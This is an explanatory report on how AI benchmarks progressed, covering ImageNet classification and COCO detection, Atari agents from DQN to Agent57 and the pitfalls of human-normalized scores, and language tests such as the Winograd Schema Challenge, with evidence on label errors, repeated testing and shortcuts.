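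The network had five convolutional layers, followed by three layers in which every unit connected to every unit in the previous layer. It had 60 million weights, and training took five to six days on two graphics cards. Its error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The often-quoted figure of 15.3% is for a version trained on extra images.

Most of AlexNet's ingredients were old. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron had a similar structure in 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained convolutional networks with backpropagation from 1989. According to Girshick and colleagues, such networks were popular in the 1990s but fell out of fashion with the rise of support vector machines, a different type of classifier. They list two of AlexNet's changes to LeCun's design. Its units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, which speeds up training. It also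 used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on particular combinations of them.

In a 2013 email that Grace reproduces, LeCun called the method "my good old convolutional net" with a few tricks. He credited the result to a very efficient program for graphics chips, which let the team train a network in about a week and spend eight months trying out improvements. LeCun had an obvious reason to stress how old the method was, but other results support his account. In Eckersley and Nasser's data, the record on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories, rose from 80.0% correct in July 2011 to 88.8% in June 2012. Researchers in Switzerland set the new record with a set of convolutional networks trained on graphics chips, four months before AlexNet won.

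ImageNet's size also mattered, because a network with 60 million weights can memorize a small training set. But only two ImageNet contests came before AlexNet, too few to establish what the trend would have been without AlexNet.

### Deeper networks

In 2013 the large majority of entries used convolutional networks, and the main advances of the next two years came from making the networks deeper.

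VGG, from the University of Oxford, came second in 2014 with an error rate of 7.3%. Its developers compared networks with up to 19 layers of weights. They used very small filters, which are the patterns that a convolutional layer detects. Two layers of 3-by-3 filters cover the same 5-by-5 window as one layer of 5-by-5 filters, but for one input and one output channel they need 18 weights instead of 25. The extra layer also lets the network represent more complicated patterns.

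GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had 22 layers. At each stage it applied filters of several sizes side by side to pick up both small details and larger shapes. Extra layers first condensed the data, which kept computation manageable. Later networks kept getting more efficient, and Hernandez and Brown measured how much less computation they needed to match AlexNet.

Simply adding more layers eventually stopped working. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that very deep networks of the ordinary kind did worse than shallower ones even on their own training images, so the problem wasn't memorization. Their residual network, or ResNet, added a shortcut around every few layers:

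output = x + F(x)

where x is the input to a group of layers and F(x) is what those layers compute from it. If the extra layers aren't useful, training can push F(x) toward zero, and the input passes through almost unchanged. The layers only have to learn a correction. With these shortcuts, He and colleagues trained networks with 152 layers, and a combination of their networks won in 2015 with an error rate of 3.57%.

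### Where the 5.1% human figure came from

Russakovsky and colleagues measured human performance with two expert annotators. For each image, the annotators chose five categories from a list of 1,000 that showed 13 example pictures of each category. The first annotator practiced on 500 images, then labeled 1,500 test images at about one a minute and made 76 mistakes, an error rate of 5.1%. GoogLeNet made 102 mistakes on the same images. The second annotator practiced on 100 images, labeled 258, and had an error rate of 12.0%.

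So the famous human benchmark is one person's score. Even for that person, chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 4% to 6%. In February 2015, a Microsoft network reached an error rate of 4.94%, which *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) presents as the first published result better than the human one. That lead is far too small to show that the network was better than the annotator. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) instead credits ResNet with passing humans first. ResNet came later, but its 3.57% error rate is clearly below the annotator's range.

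Many of the annotator's mistakes came from not knowing the categories well. The annotator confused similar breeds or species in 28 cases, and in another 18 did not realize that the right category was on the list. Someone with more practice or expert knowledge of dogs would probably have avoided many of these mistakes. GoogLeNet had trouble with images that people find easy. Small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, caused 22 of its mistakes and none of the annotator's, and it also did worse than the annotator on drawings and filtered photos.

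Both annotators labeled 204 of the images. If either person's answer counted, the error rate was 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet. Russakovsky and colleagues suggest that a group of people could therefore do much better than one person. But the comparison with GoogLeNet favors the humans, because two people could make up to ten different guesses between them while GoogLeNet had five.

The Microsoft team cautioned that its result didn't mean machines were better than humans at recognizing objects in general. That seems right, since the test rewarded knowledge of 1,000 particular labels.

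### Detection catches up

At the workshop for the 2012 ImageNet contest, researchers argued about whether AlexNet's success would carry over to detection on PASCAL. A year later, Girshick and colleagues answered the question with R-CNN. It worked in four steps:

1. An existing method proposed about 2,000 regions of the picture that might contain an object.
2. The program stretched or squeezed each region into a square of 227 by 227 pixels, and a network much like AlexNet turned it into a list of 4,096 numbers.
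3. A separate classifier for each kind of object scored every list.
4. The program removed lower-scoring boxes that overlapped too much with better ones.

PASCAL had too few labeled boxes to train such a large network from scratch. Girshick and colleagues trained it on ImageNet's classification images, then adjusted it using PASCAL's boxes. The second stage added 8 percentage points.

On VOC's 2010 test, R-CNN scored 53.7%, more than 13 points above the best earlier result of 40.4%. The best score had risen by less than 4 points in the previous three years. The deformable part model scored 33.4%. An older system that used the same proposed regions but hand-designed features scored 35.1%, while R-CNN scored 50.2% without its final step of adjusting the boxes. Most of the improvement therefore came from the learned features, though R-CNN also had the advantage of ImageNet's training images.

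ImageNet's detection contest began in 2013 with 200 kinds of object, and the winning score rose from 22.6% that year to 43.9% in 2014. The organizers had added training data, and the 2014 winner also used the classification images. Russakovsky and colleagues compared the same or similar systems with and without the extra data, and estimated that each addition raised the score by only about 1 to 4 points. Better methods therefore accounted for most of the 21-point rise.

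Most entries in the 2013 detection contest used convolutional networks in some way, but their scores ranged only from 1.0% to 22.6%. R-CNN later scored 31.4% on the same test. Detection lagged behind classification partly because researchers first had to work out how to apply the networks to many possible locations in an image and how to train them with few labeled boxes.

### COCO and stricter boxes

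COCO, which Microsoft researchers and others released in 2014, became the main detection benchmark after PASCAL. It has more than 328,000 images, in which people outlined 2.5 million objects. Many of the objects are small or partly hidden.

PASCAL gives full credit to any box with an overlap above 50%, so placing the box more accurately doesn't raise the detector's score. COCO calculates average precision at ten overlap thresholds, from 50% to 95% in steps of 5 points, and averages the results. In the example with four dogs, box 3 has an overlap of 67%, so it counts at only the four lowest thresholds. No box counts at 95%. The five boxes score 57% under PASCAL's rule and about 38% under COCO's.

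COCO left far more room for improvement than PASCAL VOC. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues won the first COCO detection contest with a system that used ResNet. It scored 59.0% at the 50% overlap threshold but only 37.4% on COCO's full measure. A version of their system had already reached 83.8% on PASCAL's 2012 test.

The Chinese company Megvii won the 2017 COCO contest with a score of 52.5%. Later records came increasingly from detectors that used transformers, and Co-DETR reached 66.0% in 2023. Progress therefore slowed from about 7.5 percentage points a year between 2015 and 2017 to a little over 2 between 2017 and 2023.

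A perfect score is probably impossible, so a model that scores 66% probably has less than 34 points left to gain. Russakovsky and colleagues put the average error in human-drawn boxes at about 5 pixels in each dimension. Shifting a 100-pixel box by that much reduces the overlap to 90%, which fails COCO's strictest threshold. COCO's outlines may be more accurate, but even an error of a pixel or two matters for small objects.

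### Label errors and new test sets

Errors in ImageNet's labels also make the last few percentage points of improvement harder to interpret. Russakovsky and colleagues found that 5 of their 1,500 images, or 0.3%, had the wrong label. That would have been a small part of GoogLeNet's 6.7% error rate in 2014, but it equals about an eighth of the winner's 2.3% in 2017. Their estimate is probably low, because they found these labels while inspecting mistakes by the annotator and GoogLeNet. They would have had no reason to check a wrong label that both had included among their five guesses.

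Curtis Northcutt and colleagues searched more systematically in 2021. They used software to flag suspicious labels in ImageNet's validation set, a separate collection of 50,000 images, and had people check the flagged labels. They estimated that at least 6% of the set's labels were wrong. Researchers now usually report how often a network's first guess is right on this set, and Google's CoCa reached 91.0% in 2022. Wrong labels could therefore account for a large part of the remaining 9%. The share is unclear because a network can also learn to repeat the labelers' mistakes.

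In 2020, Lucas Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for the ImageNet validation images and found that recent networks had improved much less on these than on the original labels. This suggested that some of the apparent progress had come from predicting ImageNet's particular labels better, without recognizing the objects any better.

Repeated testing is another concern. Eckersley and Nasser's list includes a score of 4.58% from April 2015, marked as withdrawn. The team, from the Chinese company Baidu, had used extra accounts to test its system at least 200 times, although the rules allowed only two submissions a week.

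In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set to check whether the field had gradually fitted its systems to the old one. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could. First-guess accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the networks stayed in nearly the same order, and those with higher scores on the old test led by even more on the new one. If the gains had come from fitting the old test, these leads should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and that even small differences in how people select photographs can change scores substantially.

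The overall improvement is therefore more reliable than any particular error rate. The fall from 28.2% to 2.3% is far too large for label errors or repeated testing to explain, but a half-point lead near the end may owe little to better object recognition. The organizers ended the classification contest after 2017. *Introduction to Computer Vision* says it has essentially served its purpose as a benchmark, and newer networks have little room left to improve on it.

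## Atari scores relative to human players

Video games keep score automatically, so researchers can use them to compare programs without the hand labeling that image contests require. They tested programs on dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, and scaled the results so that random play is 0% and a professional human tester is 100%. On the standard set of 57 games, the median score rose from 79% in 2015 to about 2,000% in 2019. In 2020 Agent57 became the first system to beat the tester on all 57 games, but the game that took it longest required the equivalent of 41 years of play, whereas the tester had practiced each game for about two hours.

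### The Arcade Learning Environment

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced free software that lets a program play Atari games. The program receives the screen and the score, and chooses among 18 actions. The team wanted a test of general ability, and liked that the games were varied and that others had designed them for people to play.

The programs used reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and learning from the resulting rewards, in this case game points. Each program described the screen with hand-designed features, such as which colors appeared in which areas, and predicted future points from a weighted sum of them. The researchers adjusted the methods on five games, then tested them on 50 others. After 5,000 practice rounds per game, the learning programs beat simple strategies, such as random play or repeating one action,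 on 40 of the 55 games. One method that looked for objects did reasonably well on the first five games but much worse on the new ones.

Tree search, the method behind the Go programs of the time, did far better than the learning programs. It scored 290,700 on Asterix, while the best learning program scored 987. But it used a copy of the game to try out moves in advance, and took about 15 seconds to make each decision.

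### Three ways to average

Raw scores aren't comparable across games, since a good player gets about 15 points in Pong and tens of thousands in Seaquest. Researchers therefore convert them:

human-normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the standard reference values for Breakout, which are 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human tester. An agent (the program playing the game) that scores 16.1 is halfway between the two, so it gets 50%.

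The choice of average matters a great deal. Here are three invented agents on five games:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 2,000% | 400% | 130% |
| Game 2 | 50% | 300% | 120% |
| Game 3 | 40% | 200% | 110% |
| Game 4 | 10% | 20% | 110% |
| Game 5 | 0% | 10% | 105% |
| Mean | 420% | 186% | 115% |
| Median | 40% | 200% | 110% |
| Minimum | 0% | 10% | 105% |

A has the best mean because of a single game. B has the best median, although it can barely play two of the games. C has the lowest mean but is the only one that beats the human on every game.

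### Deep Q-learning

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the hand-designed features with a convolutional network, the type of network that had won the ImageNet contest a year earlier. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates a value Q for each action: the points the agent can expect from then on, with later points counting for less. It learns as follows:

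1. The network receives the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 gray pixels, and gives a Q value for every action.
2. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value. Sometimes it acts at random instead, always at first and 10% of the time after a million frames.
3. It stores the screens, the action, the reward and the next screens in a memory of recent experiences.
4. It draws 32 experiences at random from the memory and calculates a target for each.
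5. It adjusts the network's weights to bring the Q values closer to the targets, then repeats the process.

The target is

r + γ × (highest Q value for the next screens)

where r is the reward and γ, the discount factor, is usually 0.99. Suppose the network gave a move a value of 10. The move earned 1 point, and the best action afterward has a value of 12. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.88, so training raises the estimate of 10 a little.

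The random draws in step 4 matter because consecutive screens are nearly identical, and training on them in order can make learning unstable. DQN also treated every gain as +1 and every loss as −1 during training. This let the team use nearly the same settings for all games, but it removed the difference between large and small gains.

The table gives the average scores from 2013, and compares DQN with the better of two earlier learning methods that used hand-designed features.

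| Game | Random | Earlier method | DQN | Human | DQN, human-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

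DQN's median score on these games was 53%, compared with 16% for the earlier methods. Its mean was higher, at 143%, mostly because of Breakout. It did worst on games that require planning further ahead.

*From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that DQN beat earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 Atari games and reached over 75% of the human score on more than half of the 49.

### From Rainbow to MuZero

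Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined six improvements to DQN that researchers had developed separately:

- Prioritized replay draws more often on experiences that the network predicted badly.
- Multi-step learning adds up the actual rewards from three steps before relying on a prediction.
- Distributional learning predicts how likely different totals are, instead of only the average.
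- Noisy networks explore by adding adjustable randomness to the weights.
- Double Q-learning chooses the next action with one network and values it with another, which reduces overestimates.
- Dueling networks estimate the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action.

When the team removed one improvement at a time, the first two mattered most and the last two made little difference to the median. Rainbow and DQN each trained on one graphics chip for 200 million frames per game, but Rainbow matched DQN's best median after 7 million, which is unusually clean evidence of algorithmic progress.

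The next gains came partly from training on much more gameplay. In *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*, Horgan, Quan and colleagues (2018) ran 360 copies of a game at once. The copies explored to different degrees and stored their experience in a shared memory, from which a single network learned. This system, Ape-X, collected about 50,000 frames a second. R2D2 added a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, so the agent could use things no longer on the screen.

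*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which added planning. Its network is trained to turn the screen into a list of numbers and predict how each action would change them. From these numbers it predicts rewards, promising actions and future points, which a tree search uses to choose a move. Unlike the tree search of 2012, MuZero doesn't need a copy of the game. Planning helped less in Atari than in Go, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate. MuZero played Atari well even when it searched only one continuation per move.

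| System | Year | Median score | Frames per game | Equivalent playing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 79% | 200 million | 39 days |
| Rainbow | 2017 | 223% | 200 million | 39 days |
| Ape-X | 2018 | 434% | 22.8 billion | 12 years |
| R2D2 | 2019 | 1,921% | 37.5 billion | 20 years |
| MuZero | 2019 | 2,041% | 20 billion | 11 years |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 1,933% | Up to 90 billion | 48 years |

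More play doesn't fully explain the higher scores. R2D2's median score was over four times that of Ape-X with only 1.6 times as many frames. A version of MuZero that reused old experience reached 731% with 200 million frames, more than three times Rainbow's score, although the two may have used very different amounts of computation.

Scores on the hardest few games barely improved, even as the median score soared. Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020) point out in their *Agent57* blog post that agents from 2019 still struggled with the same games as agents from 2012. MuZero scored 27,469% on Beam Rider but did no better than random play on Venture.

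### The four games that held out

The hardest games for AI agents were Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Skiing and Solaris. The first two are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of actions to reach the first reward, and DQN's occasional random moves almost never get that far, so the agent usually has no reward to learn from. If a reward required ten specific actions in a row, each chosen from 18, random play would find it about once in 3.6 trillion attempts.

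In Skiing and Solaris, agents struggle to connect a reward to the action that caused it. A skier loses five seconds for each missed gate, but the game applies the whole penalty at the end of the run. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 15 actions a second, a reward 7 seconds away counts for about 37% of its value, and one a minute away counts for almost nothing. Raising the discount factor to 0.9999 gives a reward 11 minutes away that same 37% weight, but makes learning less stable.

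*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) built on Never Give Up, an earlier agent that gives itself a bonus for novelty. The bonus is larger when a screen differs from earlier ones in the same game, and the agent multiplies it by up to five if the screen is also unfamiliar from training as a whole. Agent57 learns 32 ways of playing, from very exploratory to purely point-seeking, with discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999. A controller tries these and favors those that earn the most points, using a rule similar to the one Go programs used to choose which moves to search. Agent57 also uses separate networks to predict points and bonuses, because a single network had failed on games such as Surround.

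Agent57 passed the human tester on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but it took 78 billion to pass the tester on Skiing, the last game. Other agents had already beaten the tester on some of the hard games. Never Give Up had beaten the tester on Pitfall, and R2D2 could do so on Skiing with a discount factor of 0.9999, though that setting hurt its results on other games. Agent57 improved on these agents by beating the tester on every game with the same algorithm.

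Skiing also shows how uneven the human scale is. The tester's run was so good that a perfect one would score only 108%.

### Learning from two hours of play

Two hours of play is 432,000 frames, so Agent57 needed about 180,000 times as much practice on Skiing as the tester. The comparison slightly favors the tester, because a person already knows that balls bounce and that skiers should go between the flags. But much of the gap came from inefficient learning, and later systems reduced it. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, which reached human level on all the games with about 1/200 as many frames as Agent57. On Alien, MEME scored about 41,000 after 200 million frames, compared with about 3,100 for Agent57 after a billion frames and 7,128 for the tester.

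Researchers separately track scores for agents that get about as much practice as the human tester did. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) describes the Atari 100k benchmark as having 26 games and allowing 100,000 steps on each. Each step lasts four frames, so an agent gets just under two hours of play per game.

Results on this benchmark are still very uneven. *NASDAQ* (2026) gives raw scores for its own method and for DreamerV3, an agent that practices inside a learned model of the game. Some of them convert as follows:

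| Game | DreamerV3 | NASDAQ |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | About 680% | About 620% |
| Assault | 89% | 87% |
| Battle Zone | 52% | 7% |
| Alien | 13% | 14% |
| Freeway | 0% | 44% |

In November 2026, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* reported that the agent MeanQ-BBF clearly outperformed an enlarged version of BBF, an earlier agent, across the full range of scores.

General-purpose AI models don't yet play Atari games as well as specialized agents. *AtariBench* (2026) used 30-second stretches of play to test models that process both images and text. Agents trained on the particular game came first in 14 of 16 games.

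### How good was the human?

The human-normalized score depends heavily on which human sets the reference. In 2012 Bellemare and colleagues recorded a beginner's average of 156 points on Seaquest. The later standard reference, set by a tester, is 42,055. The best learning program from the 2012 study scored 665, which is about 1,160% on the beginner's scale and 1.4% on the tester's.

The tester's scores are often far below the best human scores. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, replaced the tester's scores with human world records. Against these records, Rainbow's median score was 4.2%, or 2.6% under stricter rules. It beat the record on two games, or one under the stricter rules. It was therefore misleading to call Rainbow superhuman because its median against the tester was 223%.

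World records are a harsh standard, since some players have spent years on one game. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues treat the tester's score as reasonable performance, but acknowledge that people may be able to score much higher. Agents have also moved closer to the records. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists two agents with median scores of about 50% on the world-record scale, one of them after only 200 million frames.

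### Memorized moves and changing rules

In the original Arcade Learning Environment, the same actions always led to the same result, so an agent could score well by memorizing a sequence of moves without learning to react to the screen. One evolutionary method scored 1,720 on Space Invaders in 2013, about three times DQN's average, but Mnih and colleagues objected that it relied on finding one successful sequence.

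To make memorizing harder, researchers began each test with a random number of idle steps or from a point partway through a human expert's game. Rainbow's median score was 223% with idle starts and 153% with human starts, while DQN's was 79% and 68%. Hessel and colleagues interpret the gap between the two tests as a sign of how much an agent has overfit to its own past games. Rainbow scored well above DQN on both tests, so memorizing doesn't explain its improvement over DQN.

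In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Marlos Machado and colleagues recommended a stronger remedy called "sticky actions". 25% of the time, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose, which disrupts any fixed sequence of actions. *Dopamine* (2018) found that this usually lowered scores but left Rainbow ahead of DQN. Several benchmarks in 2026 still leave sticky actions off.

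Other rules also differed, and papers report different medians for the same agent, so small differences between published medians mean little. Bellemare and colleagues stopped games after 5 minutes, while Hessel and colleagues allowed 30. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) gives DQN a median of 48% on 49 games, compared with the 79% that others report on 57. MuZero's median is 2,041% in its developers' paper and 2,382% in the Agent57 paper.

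### Too few runs

Training the same agent twice can give very different results, because the network's initial weights and the random moves differ. MEME's average score on Bank Heist after a billion frames was about 88,000, with a spread of plus or minus 105,000. But training is expensive, so researchers often trained an agent only a few times on each game. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues used six runs for Agent57 and three for most of its rivals. They also reported each agent's highest average at any point in training, which favors agents whose scores fluctuate.

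Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues addressed the problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). Researchers now use several of their measures, including confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, as in *From Observations to Events* (2026). The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For scores of 0%, 0%, 20%, 60%, 80%, 120%, 300% and 2,000%, it is 70%, while the ordinary mean is 323%.

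*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) follows this approach with five runs per game, and averages scores over the last 10% of training instead of taking the best score. The interquartile mean is much less sensitive to a few lucky runs or easy games, but it discards the two zeros in the example. An agent that never scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge could still have a high interquartile mean, so researchers also report the average shortfall below 100%, which is 43 points in the example.

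## Language understanding tests that stayed hard until pretrained transformers

Many tests of language understanding come with few or no practice questions, unlike Atari games, which agents could practice for years. One such test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, measures whether a program can identify what a pronoun refers to. People get about 92% of its questions right. Programs scored little better than guessing until 2018, then reached 90% by the end of 2019. The main change was pretraining, in which a network first learns from large amounts of ordinary text. It is less clear how much these programs understood, because the tests had flaws that a program could exploit.

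### Quick gains, then slow ones

Parsing means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. Grace lists reported accuracies of 60% to 77% in 1989, 90% in 1992, 92.0% in 2005 and 93.2% in 2008. After the early jump, the error rate fell by about a third between 1992 and 2008. That estimate is approximate, because the later figures aren't directly comparable and researchers may have fitted their parsers to a few heavily used collections of text.

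Progress was also gradual in coreference resolution, the task of finding the phrases in a text that refer to the same thing. DARPA-funded evaluations in the 1990s gave researchers large amounts of hand-labeled text. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes progress over the next decade as steady but in small increments.

In an email that Grace reproduces, Ernest Davis estimated that linking each pronoun to the nearest possible noun is right 75% to 80% of the time. A program can therefore get a fair score without understanding anything, and other statistical patterns add a few points. The remaining cases often depend on meaning.

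Davis gave information extraction as another example of slow progress. In 1979 a graduate student's program, FRUMP, picked out facts from news stories about earthquakes and similar events with about 40% accuracy. About 35 years later, systems had reached roughly 65%. Davis warned that the two figures come from very different tests.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that would defeat such rules. The test is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators instead of the councilmen.

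Here is a simpler pair of the same kind:

- Nina lent Carla an umbrella because she had two.
- Nina lent Carla an umbrella because she had none.

"She" refers to Nina in the first sentence and Carla in the second. The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair. A rule that ignores the changed word, such as picking the nearest noun, gives the same answer for both sentences (here, Carla), so it is right half the time on average.

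Levesque also wanted questions that simple word statistics could not answer. A sentence about a race car passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast would be too easy, since "race car" and "fast" often appear together. In the umbrella pair, "two" and "none" have no particular connection to either name, so it seemed that a program would need to know that people lend things they can spare to people who lack them.

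These rules made the questions hard to write. Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour. The usual version has 273 questions and no training set. With so few questions, a small lead over guessing could easily be luck. If ten programs all guess, the chance that at least one scores above 55% is more than one in three.

### The 2016 contest

The Winograd Schema Challenge ran as a contest only once, in 2016. The first round had 60 pronoun questions, mostly from published fiction and nonfiction, without the paired sentences that Winograd schemas use. To win $25,000, a program had to score at least 90% in both this round and a second round of Winograd schemas.

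Six programs from four teams entered the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, report a best score of 48.3%. Unexpected punctuation in the input had confused one team's programs, two of which scored 58.3% (35 of 60 questions) on corrected files.

In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, volunteers chose the intended answer 91% of the time on the larger pool from which the organizers took the challenge's 60 questions. Random guessing would have scored 44% on that pool, because some questions had more than two possible answers.

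No program qualified for the second round, so the organizers never held it. The often-quoted 58% comes from the first round, which did not use Winograd schemas. On the 273 schema questions, the winning team's method scored 52.8%, about eight more correct answers than guessing would give.

### Learning from ordinary text

Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, made the first large improvement. They used neural language models, which predict each word from the ones before it. The method needs no pronoun questions for practice:

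1. Replace the pronoun with each candidate, giving "because Nina had two" and "because Carla had two".
2. Ask the language model how probable the words after the name are in each version.
3. Choose the candidate that makes those words more probable.

Scoring only the words after the name usually worked better than scoring the whole sentence. A whole-sentence score can favor one candidate before the model reaches the word that decides the answer.

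Fourteen recurrent networks together scored 63.7%. A transformer that Trinh and Le trained on Wikipedia scored only 54.1%, so using a transformer wasn't enough alone. The training text mattered a great deal. A single recurrent network scored 62.6% after training on web documents that shared many word sequences with the test questions, though not the answers. That was slightly better than ten networks trained on other text.

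The next gains came from much larger pretrained transformers. OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word, and Google trained BERT to fill in words hidden in a passage. RoBERTa is a version of BERT trained on far more text. Developers can use such a model as it is or fine-tune it by training it further on examples of one task. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned RoBERTa on about 40,000 new questions in the style of Winograd's.

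| Date | System | Fine-tuned on pronoun questions? | Score on the 273 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Trinh and Le's recurrent networks | No | 63.7% |
| 2019 | BERT | No | 60.3% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | No | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT | Yes | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa | Yes | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | No | 88.3% |

Before pretraining, a program had to learn both the form of a task and the relevant facts about the world from that task's examples, unless its builders supplied the facts by hand. A few thousand examples can't cover all the subjects people mention, such as lending, weather and furniture. A pretrained network has already learned many of these facts from general text, so the examples mainly have to teach it the form of the task.

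Pretraining also lets one better model raise scores on many tests at once. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, found that gains on language benchmarks were modest until 2018, and that large gains then clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019. Winograd scores followed the same pattern more sharply.

### Entailment, LAMBADA and GLUE

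In textual entailment tests, a system must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In LAMBADA, it must predict the last word of a passage. Trinh and Le count recurrent networks' results on LAMBADA among the early successes of language models, so some progress on these tests came before transformers.

WNLI, one of the language tasks in the 2018 GLUE collection, turns Winograd questions into entailment questions. A system must decide, for example, whether "Carla had two" follows from "Nina lent Carla an umbrella because she had two." In 2018, systems based on BERT did no better than always giving the more common answer. The best score rose to 74.7% in May 2019 and 89.0% in June, compared with 96.1% for people. The test has only 145 questions, so the 89.0% score has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

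Some of this rise came from changing the task's format. Kocijan and colleagues found the task much easier for a model when they converted it back into a choice between two candidates, and later successful systems did the same. The 2018 result therefore understated what BERT could do. SuperGLUE, a 2019 successor to GLUE, used the same examples but asked about the pronoun directly.

### School science exams

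Science exam results are also available from both before and after pretrained transformers. In 2016 the Allen Institute for AI finished a public contest on eighth-grade science questions, each with four answer options. Schoenick, Clark and colleagues (2016) report in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* that the winner scored 59.3%. A simple search of Wikipedia scored 40.7%, and guessing would score 25%.

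The winning program relied mainly on text search, and its builder estimated that search alone could score 55%. All three prizewinners thought scores of 80% or more would require deeper reasoning with scientific knowledge.

Three years later the institute's own program, Aristo, scored 91.6% on questions from New York's eighth-grade Regents science exam and over 83% on the twelfth-grade exam. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) reported in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* that scores rose from roughly 60% to over 90% in three years. The earlier 59.3% came from a different program and different questions, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain.

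Aristo combined eight question-answering programs. Some searched for text or measured word associations, and others linked facts. Programs built on BERT and RoBERTa came to dominate the results. They retrieved relevant sentences, processed them along with the question and each possible answer, and chose the highest-scoring answer. The developers had fine-tuned the models on general reading questions, then on science questions.

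The exam score covers only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. But Clark and colleagues checked for several kinds of shortcut:

- **Memorized exams:** On eighth-grade exams from 2017 to 2019, which weren't part of the project's data, Aristo averaged 93.3%.
- **Clues in the answers:** A version that saw only the answer options scored 38% across all the test sets.
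- **Too few wrong options:** Adding four wrong answers chosen to fool Aristo lowered its scores by about 10% on average.

These results make simple cheating an unlikely explanation, but Aristo's abilities were still uneven. It scored 94% on a test of the word "not" without special training, but only 6% on counting the objects a person was holding, because it kept choosing "three". It also missed a question about the length of the Moon's orbit. It had found sentences giving 27.3 days but didn't connect them with the answer "30 days".

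### The evidence for shortcuts

In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that the Winograd challenge would attract clever tricks instead of work on understanding. Once programs did well, researchers looked for such tricks.

Some questions broke Levesque's rules. In one, a tree falls through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, but people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees. Researchers found 37 questions like this among the 273. Removing them barely changed the best scores. In *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), RoBERTa fine-tuned on WinoGrande scored 89.7% with them and 89.5% without them.

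Elazar and colleagues then gave credit only if the model got both sentences of a pair right. Its score fell to 79.4%, while guessing would get 25%. The size of the drop implies that in every failed pair, about a fifth of the total, the model got exactly one sentence right, so it picked the same candidate twice despite the changed word. In the other pairs, it changed its answer correctly, which no rule that ignores the word could do.

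In another test, the researchers cut each question down to a nonsensical fragment containing the pronoun, such as "because she had two". Without the rest of the sentence, the model should have scored 50%, but it scored 64.9%. Some of the original questions therefore gave away their answers, though far too few to explain a score near 90%. On WinoGrande, the model scored 53.1% on the same test.

Their most serious objection was that fine-tuning on thousands of pronoun questions had supplied much of the apparent common sense. To test this without fine-tuning, they named the person or object in the sentence and asked models to fill in the word that decides the answer, such as "large" or "small". The models did no better than chance when credited only for answering both sentences in a pair correctly.

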